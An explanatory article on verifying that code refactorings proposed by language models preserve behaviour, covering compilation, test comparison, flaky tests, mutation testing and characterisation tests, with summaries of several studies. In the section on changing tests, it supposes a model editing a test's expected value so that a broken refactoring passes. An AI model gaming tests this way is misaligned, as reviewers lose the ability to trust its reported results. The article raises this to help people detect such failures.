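# Checking that code refactorings proposed by language models preserve behaviour

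## What a refactoring has to leave unchanged

In the standard definition, from the programmer Martin Fowler's *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004), a refactoring is a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". Programmers refactor by renaming things, splitting long functions, merging duplicated code and moving code between files, usually in small steps.

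For decades programmers have refactored by hand or with commands in their editors. Now they also ask large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and write new text in reply to a request. The new version of the code that a model writes is only a candidate refactoring until somebody accepts it, because nothing in the way a model produces text guarantees that the old and new code do the same thing.

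Take a Python function that adds sales tax to a price, with a default rate of 20%:

```python
def total(price, rate=None):
    if rate is None:
        rate = 0.2
    return price * (1 + rate)
```

A programmer asks a model to tidy it up, and the model replaces the test with a single line:

```python
def total(price, rate=None):
    rate = rate or 0.2
    return price * (1 + rate)
```

The new version is shorter and uses a common Python idiom. Both versions return 120 for `total(100)`. But `or` skips any value that Python treats as false, including zero, so `total(100, 0)`, the price of a tax-exempt item, returned 100 before and now returns 120 without raising an error.

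### Safety by precondition

The idea of building safety into the refactoring itself goes back to William Opdyke's doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992). Opdyke defined 26 small refactorings for C++ programs and three large ones built from them. Each has preconditions that the program must meet before a tool may make the edit, and if the program meets them, the edit preserves behaviour.

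A compiler can't check that a refactoring preserves behaviour, as one of Opdyke's examples shows. A class contains a function F1. A subclass inherits F1 and has its own function F2, with the same argument and return types, and a third function, F3, that calls F1. If someone renames F2 to F1, the program still compiles, but F3 now calls the renamed function instead of the inherited one. A tool can prevent this by checking whether the new name matches an inherited function before it changes the code. Opdyke lists seven properties that refactoring easily violates. Recompiling could flag violations of six, such as distinct class names and type-safe assignments, but it might miss violations of the seventh, that references and operations keep the same meaning.

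An editor command built on this plan performs one known refactoring, so its designers could work out in advance what to check. They don't always succeed. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 bugs in Rope, a Python refactoring tool. A request to "tidy this up" comes with no list of things to check. The model's line in `total` still has a precondition, that no caller ever passes a zero rate or anything else Python counts as false. A rule-based tool would have to establish that or refuse the edit. The code a model returns looks the same whether or not the model took the precondition into account, so the finished code has to be checked afterwards.

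### What a caller can notice

Opdyke's definition requires a program to produce the same outputs from the same inputs before and after a refactoring. He pictures a circle around the affected code. Anything inside it may change as long as the results, including side effects, look the same from outside. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021), a review of 28 studies of ways to check this, still starts from Opdyke's definition. This property is usually called semantic equivalence, which means that the old and new code have the same observable behaviour on every permitted input.

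That leaves open what counts as observable. Callers and users can rely on much more than the value a function returns.

| What a caller may notice | A rewrite that changes it |
|---|---|
| Return value, including its type | The function returns a generator where it used to return a list, so the caller can loop over the result only once |
| Exceptions | `prices[key]` becomes `prices.get(key)`, and a missing key now gives `None` instead of an error |
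| Side effects and their order | `any([send(m) for m in msgs])` loses its square brackets; the old line sent every message, the new one stops at the first success |
| Mutation of arguments | `items = sorted(items)` becomes `items.sort()`, which reorders the caller's own list |
| Public signature | The parameter `rate` becomes `tax_rate`, and calls that spell out `rate=0` fail |
| Numerical precision | `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 in Python, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6 |
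| Speed and memory | A lookup in a set becomes a search through a list, which slows down as the list grows |
| Concurrency | A read of a shared counter moves outside its lock, and two threads can act on the same old value |

People who write about refactoring disagree about some of these rows, most clearly the one on speed. The book chapter *Changing Software* (2004) rules out functional changes but accepts that a refactoring may make a program faster or slower. In *A Survey of Software Refactoring*, Mens and Tourwé (2004) point out that an operation's execution time is an essential part of behaviour in real-time software, and that memory use and power consumption can matter just as much in embedded devices. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) ask models for faster code and call the result a refactoring,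 so a change in speed is the purpose. All three positions make sense for the software their authors have in mind.

Whether a refactoring has to preserve a function's signature depends on who calls the function. Fowler (2007) writes in *Is Changing Interfaces Refactoring* that changing an interface is a refactoring provided that you change all the callers too. That is possible if `total` is in one company's code and every call to it is in the same repository. If `total` belongs to a library that other people have installed, nobody can find all the callers, and the interface becomes part of the observable behaviour. Python makes callers harder to find even within one repository, because a program can build a function's name as a string while it runs.

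Taken literally, the definition seems to forbid nearly everything. The Code Whisperer's *What Is Refactoring* describes the objection that almost any non-trivial change risks altering something that somebody could observe. For example, moving three lines into a new function adds an entry to the error report that Python prints when those lines crash, but hardly anyone would call that a change in behaviour. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* notes that formal definitions of what a program means avoid this problem by leaving some things out. A reviewer also has to choose what to leave out, and should do so before looking at the candidate. Oliveira and colleagues, for instance, define the behaviour to preserve as outputs, exceptions, externally visible state, and timing or synchronisation. They treat added logging as a possible change in behaviour and ignore edits to comments.

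Whether the candidate preserves the behaviour of `total` depends on which inputs are permitted and which behaviour has to be preserved. If zero is a permitted rate, the candidate changes behaviour. If the shop's rules guarantee that any rate a caller supplies is above zero, `total(100, 0)` is not a permitted input and the two versions are equivalent for every number that can arrive. A form field that a customer left blank might also lead to the call `total(100, "")`. The old code stops with an error because Python can't add 1 to a piece of text, while the new code returns 120. That difference matters only if exceptions on bad input are on the list of behaviour to preserve. A reviewer who settles these points only after seeing a mismatch will be tempted to decide that nobody uses the input that caused it.

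### Four questions about one candidate

Studies of refactoring by language models often put four different questions under the heading of correctness:

1. Does the new code parse or compile?
2. Does it behave the same as the old code?
3. Is it the refactoring that somebody asked for?
4. Is the code better?

Strictly speaking, code is syntactically valid if it parses, but studies often use the term to mean that the code also compiles, which is a stronger claim. Neither parsing nor compiling implies that behaviour is unchanged, as `total` shows.

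A refactoring must also change the code's structure, since a model that returns the original code untouched preserves its behaviour. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, therefore require a structural objective as well as a behavioural one. Dristi and Dwyer sensibly told their models to output the original program if they could not safely improve it, but a model that does so is scored as equivalent without having refactored anything.

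*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested nine models on 1,099 refactorings that developers had made in Java projects, naming the operation each time, for example extracting part of a method into a new one. One check compiled the result and ran the project's tests. The other used RefactoringMiner, a tool that recognises refactorings by comparing the structure of old and new code, to check for the requested operation. With DeepSeek-V3, 554 candidates passed the first check and 674 the second, but only 457 passed both. Thus 97 compiled and passed the tests although RefactoringMiner did not detect the requested refactoring, and 217 contained the refactoring but failed to compile or broke a test. In a setup with several cooperating agents, some failures were empty methods that still compiled and passed the tests.

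DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, and the separate counts are more useful than the overall performance. On a sample of 200 cases, the newer GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded in 151. In most of its failures, it did only part of the requested refactoring or did a different one. However, Xu and colleagues combine compilation and tests in their first count, so that count doesn't distinguish a missing semicolon from a wrong result.

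Other researchers have written checks specifically for the requested change. *Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) pairs two kinds of test. For a renaming, one kind fails on the old code and passes only once the new name has replaced the old one. The other kind passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to guard against changes in behaviour. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) runs the project's tests and also searches the code for patterns that a human developer's refactoring removed or introduced. The best agents reached a combined score of almost 70% when given detailed instructions, but stayed below 8% when given only a general area to improve. An agent that found a good refactoring the human had not chosen would also score badly, so the low figure doesn't show that the agents broke programs or made them worse.

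Whether a refactoring improves the code is a matter of judgement. Opdyke said that applying arbitrary safe refactorings to a program is more likely to spoil its design than to improve it. Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately leave design quality out of their checks, but the benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes it. A refactoring passes that benchmark only if the behaviour tests succeed and the code also meets mandatory written criteria, including maintainability and the removal of leftovers. A reviewer might well find the model's `total` neater even though it overcharges the customer.

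### Why one mismatch outweighs a thousand matches

Old and new code are semantically equivalent only if they behave the same on every permitted input, so a single input on which they differ proves they are not equivalent. For any shop that sells tax-exempt goods, `total(100, 0)` is such an input. Someone could test both versions of `total` with a million different prices and rates, get identical answers each time, and still not know whether they agree at a rate of zero if zero was not among the rates tested.

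Dristi and Dwyer express this asymmetry as a formula. Let C be the original code, C′ the refactored code and I a set of automatically generated inputs. Their measure is 1 if C(i) = C′(i) for every i in I, and 0 otherwise. They generate 1,000 inputs for a whole program and 2,000 for a single function. A 0 means that the code's behaviour has changed, provided that the input that produced the difference is a permitted one and the program gives the same answer each time it runs. A 1 means only that the two versions agree on the inputs tested. Testing can prove that behaviour is unchanged only when every possible input can be tried, as with a function of two yes-or-no values, which has four. Nobody can try every price, because Python's whole numbers have no upper limit.

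The alternative is to reason about the code instead of running it. This can work very well for a particular pair of functions. Anyone who knows Python can see that the two versions of `total` behave differently exactly when the rate is a value other than `None` that Python counts as false. But no program can give the right answer for every pair. For any program P and input x, we can write two functions. The first returns 0. The second runs P on x, discards the result, and returns 0. These functions are equivalent exactly when P finishes on x. A program that could correctly check every pair could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Opdyke likewise found that, for a few of his refactorings, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the preconditions hold. He therefore used conservative algorithms, which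 allow an edit only when they can establish that it is safe.

Any automatic check that always returns a verdict must therefore get some cases wrong. A false acceptance is a behaviour-changing candidate that the check lets through, as a test suite whose only test is `total(100)` would do here. A false alarm is a behaviour-preserving candidate that the check rejects. For example, a rule that rejects any edit to a test for `None` would catch the model's mistake, but it would also reject `rate = 0.2 if rate is None else rate`, which is short enough and does exactly what the original did. False alarms waste a reviewer's time and block some harmless improvements, while a false acceptance can put a wrong price on a customer's bill. A check can easily avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every candidate, or all false alarms by accepting every candidate.

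## Checking that the new code parses, compiles and fits its callers

The checks that take the least compute examine a candidate refactoring without running it. A script takes the new code out of the model's reply, parses it, matches each name to a definition, checks types, compiles the file, builds the whole project and looks for callers that no longer match the new code. The order matters because the script can't look up names in code that doesn't parse. A Java compiler does several of these steps together before the program can start, while Python does much less in advance.

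| Stage | A mistake it can catch | When it comes to light in Java | When it comes to light in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the code | A sentence of explanation ends up in the source file | At compilation | On loading the file |
| Parse it | A bracket is missing | At compilation | On loading the file |
| Resolve names | The code uses a constant that doesn't exist | At compilation | When that line runs |
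| Check types | A function gets text where it expects a number | At compilation | When an operation on the text fails, if one does |
| Compile the file | The code assigns a new value to a constant | At compilation | Never, because Python doesn't enforce constants |
| Build the project | A class lacks a method that other code requires of it | When building the project | When something calls the method |
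| Check callers | A function needs one more argument than its callers supply | When building the project | When the call runs |

The model's version of `total` passes every stage, but it charges tax on tax-exempt goods because `rate or 0.2` replaces a rate of 0 with 0.2. The code parses, and it uses no names other than its two parameters. It passes type checking because `rate or 0.2` gives a number whether or not the caller supplies a rate. Every existing call still fits because the function takes the same arguments as before.

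### From the reply to a compiled file

Models tend to surround code with explanation, so the first step is to extract the code. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to refactor Java code from two open-source projects, ANTLR4 and JUnit. The prompts told the models to return only code, but the researchers still needed text patterns to pick the methods out of the replies. The parser rejected one reply from GPT-4o-mini because it contained the line `public constructor TestCase(String name) or TestCase()`, which mixes Java and English.

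Parsing is quick but catches only a small share of errors. In *RefactorAssist* (2026), syntax and structural errors such as unmatched parentheses account for 9.7% of failures. More failures came from misinterpreting the surrounding code or leaving a change unfinished. For example, a model may rename a method in one place but not in another. The code still parses, but one line now refers to a method that doesn't exist.

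A Java compiler finds that mistake when it resolves names. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues counted the compiler errors on ANTLR4, and more than half were of this type, with the message "cannot find symbol". In JUnit, one candidate called `assertNotNull` without importing it. The setup may partly explain this, since the researchers asked for a complete method, and Java imports must go at the top of the file, outside the method.

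About a fifth of the ANTLR4 errors came from defining something twice, such as two methods with the same name and arguments in one class. Others came from mismatched types or from assigning to a variable that the original code declared final. A few candidates used a shorthand introduced in Java 7, but the project was set to Java 6. That code would have compiled under newer settings, so a reviewer should compile with the project's own settings.

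### What Python leaves until run time

Suppose the model had written `rate = rate or DEFAULT_RATE` in `total`, but `DEFAULT_RATE` did not exist. Python would load the file without an error. The call `total(100, 0.1)` would also work, because `or` does not evaluate its right-hand side when the left-hand side is a non-zero number. Only a call such as `total(100)` would fail. A Java compiler would reject the equivalent code.

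Python doesn't look up names until the code runs, because a program can create them while it is running. Another file could define `DEFAULT_RATE` before the first call, so its absence from the source doesn't prove that the line using it will fail. Similarly, a variable can hold a number now and text later, and Python doesn't enforce type annotations.

Pyflakes looks for undefined names in Python code without running it, and mypy and Pyright also check types. These tools sometimes reject code that works, and they miss errors in code that creates names at run time. They are still worth running before the tests, because a test exposes an undefined name only if it runs the line that uses it.

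Missing imports are a common error in model-written code. They made up 34.6% of the import errors that *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports for code using fast-changing libraries. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of model-written code in several languages, found them so often that it added a category for them to an existing list of errors. In Python, a missing import causes an error only when the program runs code that uses the missing name, while an import from the wrong place usually fails as soon as the file loads.

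Some errors in Java also appear only at run time. A program can look up a method using a string that contains its name, and many frameworks do this internally. If a candidate refactoring renames the method but doesn't update the string, the project still compiles, but the lookup fails when the program runs.

### Who is to blame for a failed build

A failed build counts against the candidate only if the original code builds in the same environment. Old projects often don't, for instance because they depend on libraries that are no longer available. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues started with 145 refactorings that earlier researchers had confirmed by hand. The project compiled both before and after the change in only 35 cases, and they then found 18 more by checking further examples themselves. Without this check, they would have blamed the models for build failures in projects that were already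 broken.

Building the original doesn't test the script that puts the new code into the file. In this study, the script parsed the Java file into a tree, found the old method by name, swapped in the new one and added any extra methods from the model's reply. Each of these steps can go wrong. For example, a class can have several methods with the same name and different arguments, so a script that looks only at the name may replace the wrong one. The researchers suggest that their scripts could have checked whether an added method already existed.

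One group of failures on ANTLR4 looks especially suspicious. In every run, 47 or 48 of roughly 180 attempts failed because the file contained characters that Java could not read, and both models failed on the same cases. In the published example, a quoted string breaks off after a lone backslash and continues on the next line.

Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues attribute these failures to the models, but a script could easily produce the same damage. Java programmers write a line break inside quoted text as `\n`. JSON, a format programs often use to exchange text, represents that pair of characters as `\\n` and an actual line break as `\n`. A script that replaces every `\n` with a line break will therefore turn `\\n` into a backslash followed by a line break. This doesn't prove that a script was at fault, but a shared script would explain why two different models failed on the same cases run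 after run. If a script was the cause, it spoiled about a quarter of all attempts on ANTLR4, and the study's average compilation rates (38% to 51%, depending on the model and prompt) are too low.

A simple way to test the scripts that extract and insert a model's code is to run the original method through them, packaged as if it were a model's reply. If the project no longer builds, the fault is in the scripts.

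It also helps to count compilation failures caused by infrastructure separately. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026), which tests a rule-based tool, attributes 43 of 1,263 compilation failures to infrastructure. The paper also cites a finding that 67.2% of bugs in refactoring engines show up as compilation errors or crashes. Compilation is therefore a useful first check for such tools, but nearly a third of the bugs have to be found in other ways. The share could be quite different for language models.

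### Callers in other files

Compiling one file checks it against the code it uses, but the reviewer has to rebuild the whole project to check the code that depends on it. The rule-based tool in *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* sometimes made a method public so that code in a new place could call it. The edit looked fine in its own file, but subclasses that overrode the method with less accessible versions then failed to compile, since Java doesn't let a subclass make an inherited method less accessible.

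Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, looked for signs of damage outside the edited file. They chose ten files from each of 15 open-source Java projects, all with at least one code-quality warning and some visible connection to the rest of the project. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, refactored each file twice, once with a single prompt and once with a workflow in which several agents planned, wrote and checked the code. Both times, the models received a list of the methods that other files call and instructions to preserve them.

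The 1,500 attempts produced 1,455 complete Java files. The researchers didn't compile any of them. Scripts compared the text of each file before and after the change and raised three kinds of flag.

| Flag | What sets it off | Candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High contract or dependency risk | A change to the package, an annotation, a parent class, an interface, a constructor or a public or protected method, or a dependency score of at least 5 | 1,365 (93.8%) |
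| Broken caller | Another file refers to a method that the script can't find in the new version | 106 (7.3%) |
| False behavioural-equivalence indicator | A change to exception handling, conditions, critical calls or code that a framework relies on | 290 (19.9%) |

The scripts rated just 8 candidates as low risk. They marked 55 more for review and called 27 inconclusive.

The 93.8% sounds alarming until you see how easily a candidate can earn the flag. The dependency score is a simple sum:

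score = imports added + imports removed + type dependencies added + type dependencies removed + change in the number of project files used

The last term adds to the score whether the number goes up or down. A candidate that deletes five unused imports therefore scores at least 5 and counts as high risk, although no caller could notice the change. Waseem and colleagues say they chose the threshold of 5 without calibrating it against real failures. They also tried higher thresholds on the 864 candidates for which they had detailed reasons. At a threshold of 20, the scripts still flagged 82.6% of these candidates, because other rules also trigger the flag.

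Those other rules don't look very reliable. The scripts reported that 597 of the 864 candidates had changed or removed a method that other files call. For 114 of them, this was the only reason for the high-risk flag, so the same scripts had found no changed public or protected method, no removed public method and no changed constructor in those files. It is hard to see how both findings could be right. The scripts match text patterns instead of properly parsing the Java code, and the researchers warn that this can garble method signatures.

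The flag also seems to depend much more on the file than on the model's edits. With single prompts, all five models produced usable candidates for 108 files. The scripts flagged all five candidates for 99 of those files and none for the other nine. Such consistent results would be unlikely if the flag measured the quality of the edits, because the models write code in different ways.

A broken-caller flag is better evidence of a real problem, because the project won't compile if another file calls a method that no longer exists. Most of the 106 candidates with this flag affected five files or fewer, but one rewrite of a file in Google's Guava library appeared to break 42. Each model could return only one file, so it couldn't update the callers, as Fowler requires when an interface changes. Some of these candidates might therefore have been the first half of a valid refactoring. Others may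 be false alarms from the text patterns, and compiling the project would have settled most cases. A candidate without the flag may still break callers, because the scripts can miss calls that a program constructs at run time.

The study has conclusive results from relevant tests for only 65 candidates, less than 5% of the total, all from the workflow with several agents. Sixty passed and five failed. Fifty of those that passed carried the high-risk flag, so even if all five failures carried it too, 50 of the 55 flagged candidates with a conclusive result passed. This shows that a flagged candidate won't necessarily fail its tests, a point Waseem and colleagues also make when they treat the flag as a request for further checking. It doesn't show that most flagged candidates were fine, because the sample is small and the tests may have missed some changes in behaviour. Still, a reviewer learns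 very little from the flag about where to look, because 94 out of 100 candidates carry it.

The low-risk rating has a similar weakness. All eight candidates rated low-risk came from the multi-agent workflow, the only setup with any test results. They may simply have had more evidence in their favour than the rest.

### Preservation proxies

A preservation proxy is a measurable feature, such as an unchanged method signature, that suggests behaviour was preserved but does not prove it. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) uses several of these proxies to examine a workflow for removing "code smells", patterns that often indicate poor design. Three models each refactored the same 450 files from the 15 Java projects. A scanning tool then found 68% to 73% fewer smells, depending on the model. Again, the researchers did not compile or test the 1,350 candidates in their main experiment.

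| What the candidate had to preserve | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method signatures | 93.3% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| Exception handling | 95.8% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Code that frameworks rely on | 94.4% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Conditions | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Critical assertion and failure calls | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| "Complete" proxy | 88.0% | 81.8% | 90.0% |

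The complete proxy in the last row is misleadingly named, because it doesn't require candidates to pass all the other checks in the table. If it did, its pass rate could be no higher than the lowest of theirs. But for every model, far more candidates passed it than passed the check on assertion and failure calls. With Claude Opus 4.8, more also passed it than passed the check on conditions.

Assertion and failure calls stop a program or report an error when something has gone wrong. Removing one can let a program carry on with bad data, so a pass rate of 57.1% (257 of 450 files) would be serious. However, the count is the same for all three models, while the models differ on all the other rows. If they failed on the same 193 files, the 579 failures that Waseem and colleagues report are one pattern counted three times.

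There are other reasons to doubt the figure. On 150 of the files, the researchers also prompted the models directly, without the workflow. All 450 resulting candidates passed the check on assertion and failure calls, but none passed the complete proxy, although 75.1% had kept their public signatures. These uniform results, together with three identical counts in the main experiment, suggest that the scripts may be measuring something other than what the models did. The study doesn't report how many of the files originally contained an assertion or failure call. Opening a few dozen of the 193 files would probably show whether the models had deleted anything.

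The study's public-method check found 146 cases in which a model removed a public method, 71 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A full build will fail if other files in the project call the removed method, but if only outside users call it, the build will succeed and their code will break.

Most of these proxies would miss the mistake in `total`, because the function kept its signature and never contained exception handling or assertions. Only the check on conditions might catch it, because the `if` is gone.

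## Running the existing tests before and after

A test calls some code with chosen inputs and checks the outcome. Most established projects have a suite of hundreds or thousands of tests, so a reviewer can compare what old and new code actually do without writing anything new:

1. Run the whole suite on the old code several times and record the outcome of every test by name.
2. Note which tests always fail and which are flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.
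3. Apply the candidate refactoring and leave the tests alone.
4. Run the suite again in the same environment.
5. Compare the records test by test.

| Old code | New code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | This test found no difference |
| Pass | Fail | Behaviour changed, or the test relies on a name or structure that changed |
| Fail | Fail | Very little, unless the error is a different one |
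| Fail | Pass | Behaviour changed, perhaps for the better |
| Pass | Missing | The suite no longer finds or runs the test |

If a test failed before the refactoring and passes after it, the code now behaves differently, even if the new behaviour is correct. A bug fix belongs in a separate change, where somebody can check whether any caller relied on the bug.

Counting passes and failures can hide such differences. Thillen and colleagues ran each project's suite five times on the original code and five times on the human developer's refactoring. From those ten runs they took the lowest number of passes, p_min, and the highest number of failures, f_max. They accepted a candidate if

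passes ≥ p_min and failures ≤ f_max

A candidate can meet both conditions even if it breaks one test and repairs another, or if it breaks three tests while three flaky tests that failed in an earlier run happen to pass. The researchers wanted to find major regressions in suites that average 1,639 tests, and the rule is good enough for that. A reviewer with one candidate to judge can check more precisely by comparing the names of the failing tests before and after the refactoring.

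Comparing the names of the tests that ran before and after also reveals missing tests. The Python tool pytest normally runs only functions whose names start with `test`. If a candidate renames `test_zero_rate` to `check_zero_rate`, the test stops running and nothing fails. Every candidate will also pass if the suite imports an installed copy of the project instead of the edited files. Breaking a line in the edited files on purpose and checking that a test fails rules this out.

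### Flaky tests

Tests are often flaky because they share state. *Why Developers Refactor Source Code* (2021) describes two tests in a Java project that shared an object containing a circuit breaker, which blocks calls after repeated failures. If the breaker was open at the wrong moment, a test could fail even though the code was correct. The developers fixed this by moving the two tests into a separate test.

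Flaky tests are common enough to make benchmarks unreliable. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of their 106 remaining candidate tasks five times each and discarded 31 tasks because the results varied between runs.

Five runs will usually find a test that fails half the time, but may miss one that fails less often. A test that fails with probability p passes five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵. For p = 0.1 that is 59%, so the reviewer will probably mistake the test for a reliable one. If a test fails after the change, it therefore makes sense to run it another 20 times or so on both versions before concluding that the candidate caused the failure. Dismissing the failure as flaky without checking is just as risky, since a refactoring can make a reliable test flaky, for example by moving a read outside a lock.

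### What a pass depends on

Suppose the suite has two tests for `total`:

```python
def test_default_rate():
    assert total(100) == 120

def test_reduced_rate():
    assert round(total(100, 0.1), 2) == 110
```

Together, the two tests execute every line of the old function and cover both outcomes of its `if`. They also execute every line of the model's version, and both tests pass on both versions. But the model's version overcharges for tax-exempt goods, which the tests miss because neither uses a rate of zero.

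Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is thus no guarantee, but a test can't find a mistake in a line it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for pull requests written by coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In accepted pull requests, the existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

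Many of these pull requests added features, which old tests could hardly cover. Existing tests did better on 44 Python refactorings that also changed tests, running 42.9% of the changed lines on average. Error handling had some of the worst coverage. Tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines in error-handling blocks, although exceptions are part of the behaviour callers can notice. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring Activity* (2014) found the same problem in human refactorings, with tests for only 30% of those it examined in the Java library JFreeChart.

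Coverage of the old code doesn't carry over to the new code either. *A Systematic Aspect-Oriented Refactoring and Testing Strategy, and its Application to JHotDraw* points out that a refactoring can lower coverage by changing the structure under test. If a candidate replaces one table lookup with a chain of ten conditions, tests that ran the lookup may reach only two or three of the conditions, so the reviewer should measure coverage for both versions.

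A test can also run a changed line without checking anything that the change affects. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Apache project. A method originally returned a new list copied from an array. A developer shortened it to a single line that returns a fixed-size view of the array. A test that only reads the list passes before and after the change, but a caller that tries to add an element now gets an exception.

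### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a suite is. A tool makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the suite on every copy. These copies are called mutants. Here is what the two tests do with four mutants of the old `total`:

| Change to the old code | `total(100)` | `total(100, 0.1)` | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is None` becomes `is not None` | Error | 120 | Yes |
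| `0.2` becomes `0.3` | 130 | 110 | Yes |
| `1 + rate` becomes `1 - rate` | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| `rate is None` becomes `not rate` | 120 | 110 | No |

The mutation score is the number of mutants that make a test fail, divided by the number that behave differently from the original. Here it is 3/4, or 75%. The surviving mutant has the same bug as the model's refactoring, and a test for `total(100, 0)` would catch both.

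Mutation tools mostly swap operators and alter constants. The two tests would catch every mutant of that kind and still miss the model's mistake, so it is worth adding a few handwritten mutants that imitate errors models make, such as confusing zero with a missing value.

Calculating the mutation score also takes some manual work. A mutant that turns `1 + rate` into `rate + 1` behaves like the original, so no test can catch it, and someone has to recognise it and exclude it from the score. Each mutant also requires another test run, but a reviewer can save time by mutating only the code that the candidate changes. *Test Code Refactoring Unveiled* (2023) uses both mutation coverage and code coverage to measure how effective tests are.

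### When the tests have to change

If a proposed refactoring renames `total` to `price_with_tax`, every test that calls `total` fails, even if the calculation is unchanged. *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021), a study of Stack Overflow questions, found that restructuring code usually requires updating many tests, which developers struggle to do.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 170 real refactorings in seven languages. The researchers selected changes that touched both code and tests, so the benchmark doesn't show how often tests have to change, but it does give an idea of the scale. On average, the developers' refactorings involved 262 lines of code and 186 lines of tests. The researchers also had to remove tests that required one particular implementation and would have rejected correct solutions. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 41.2%. Agents failed mostly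 because they updated too few files, so a failed test on this benchmark often means the refactoring is unfinished, not that a calculation is wrong.

When the same model edits both the code and the tests, a passing suite is much weaker evidence that the refactoring preserved behaviour. A model that has broken the calculation for tax-exempt sales could make the suite pass by changing the expected result of `total(100, 0)` from 100 to 120.

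For a rename, there is a simple way to keep the old tests in use. Add one line below the renamed function:

```python
total = price_with_tax
```

Both names now work, so most old tests can run unedited. Once they pass, a second commit can update the names in the tests and delete the extra line. For a moved method, a short method in the old place can call the new one, so that calls to either place work.

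The second commit should contain only new names, imports and file locations. Changed expected values, deleted assertions, looser tolerances and newly skipped tests need an explanation. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a test edit that is easy to review. An agent gave the variables in a Java cookie test more precise types but left the expected cookie value at 42.

If edits to code and tests arrive mixed together, the reviewer can undo only the changes to test files and rerun the suite, as Dipongkor and colleagues did to measure coverage. Some tests will then fail because a name is missing, but a test that fails because of a wrong result deserves much more attention.

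Rewritten tests need checking too. In *Automated Unit Test Refactoring* (2024), a language model rewrote 879 tests, of which 95% compiled and 89% passed. The tests that passed had the same coverage as before. This is only partial evidence that they still work, because deleting an assertion can make a test useless without changing its coverage. A better check is to run the old and new tests on the same mutants and see whether the new tests catch every mutant the old ones did.

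Coding agents edit tests often. Dipongkor and colleagues found test changes in about half of the 4,387 agent-written pull requests that changed other code. Across their whole collection, 1,983 pull requests added tests and 1,500 modified existing ones, with some overlap. In one group of Java pull requests, where test edits had not improved coverage despite room for improvement, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. These deletions aren't necessarily cheating, because deleting a test is reasonable if the feature it covers is gone. The group was also small, with at most 41 pull requests, and included changes other than refactorings. Test edits increased coverage in only five of the 44 Python refactorings that had them. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a test updated only for a new name shouldn't cover anything new.

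Tests may change again during review, so the before-and-after comparison has to use their final version. According to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), when the agent Devin edited tests at the start of a pull request, the same test files were edited again later in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for OpenAI's Codex. The later edits may have come from people or agents.

Ayub and colleagues avoid the problem by testing unchanged code that calls the refactored code. If a private function is renamed, tests of the public functions that use it can run on both versions. Where the project has no suitable caller, a language model writes one. On 183 hand-labelled Java commits, this method raised no false alarms and found 53 of 95 behaviour changes. That is 56%, although the paper gives 59%, apparently because it leaves out five commits on which the tool failed. Existing callers alone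 would have exposed only about 15% of the changes that the method found. The method doesn't work when a public name changes and every caller has to change with it.

### Recording behaviour before the change

Where the existing tests are thin, the reviewer can add characterisation tests before applying the candidate. These record what the code does now, whether or not it is right. To write one, call the old code and copy its answer into the test as the expected result:

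```python
def test_current_behaviour():
    assert total(100, 0) == 100
    assert total(100, -2) == -100
```

A tax rate of −200% makes no sense, and code that returns a negative price for it probably has a bug. The test still expects that price, because a refactoring should preserve existing behaviour. Someone can fix the bug later and change the expected value in the same commit.

The expected values must come from the old code. If a model refactors `total` first and then writes tests by running its own version, it will record 120 as the right answer for a rate of zero, and the test will fail if anyone later corrects the mistake. *RefAgent* (2025) describes a system that generates tests from the original program before refactoring a Java class, using EvoSuite, a tool that aims for high coverage. If the refactored class still fails after several repair attempts, the system keeps the original.

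Generated tests can have high coverage and still miss faults. Ayub and colleagues cite a study in which automatic test generators found fewer than half of the refactoring faults. A language model may be better than these generators at suggesting awkward inputs such as zero, an empty string or a missing value. Liang and colleagues distinguish who chooses a test's input, who determines the expected output and who may edit the test. For a refactoring, the model can choose the inputs as long as the old code supplies the expected outputs and the model can't edit them afterwards.

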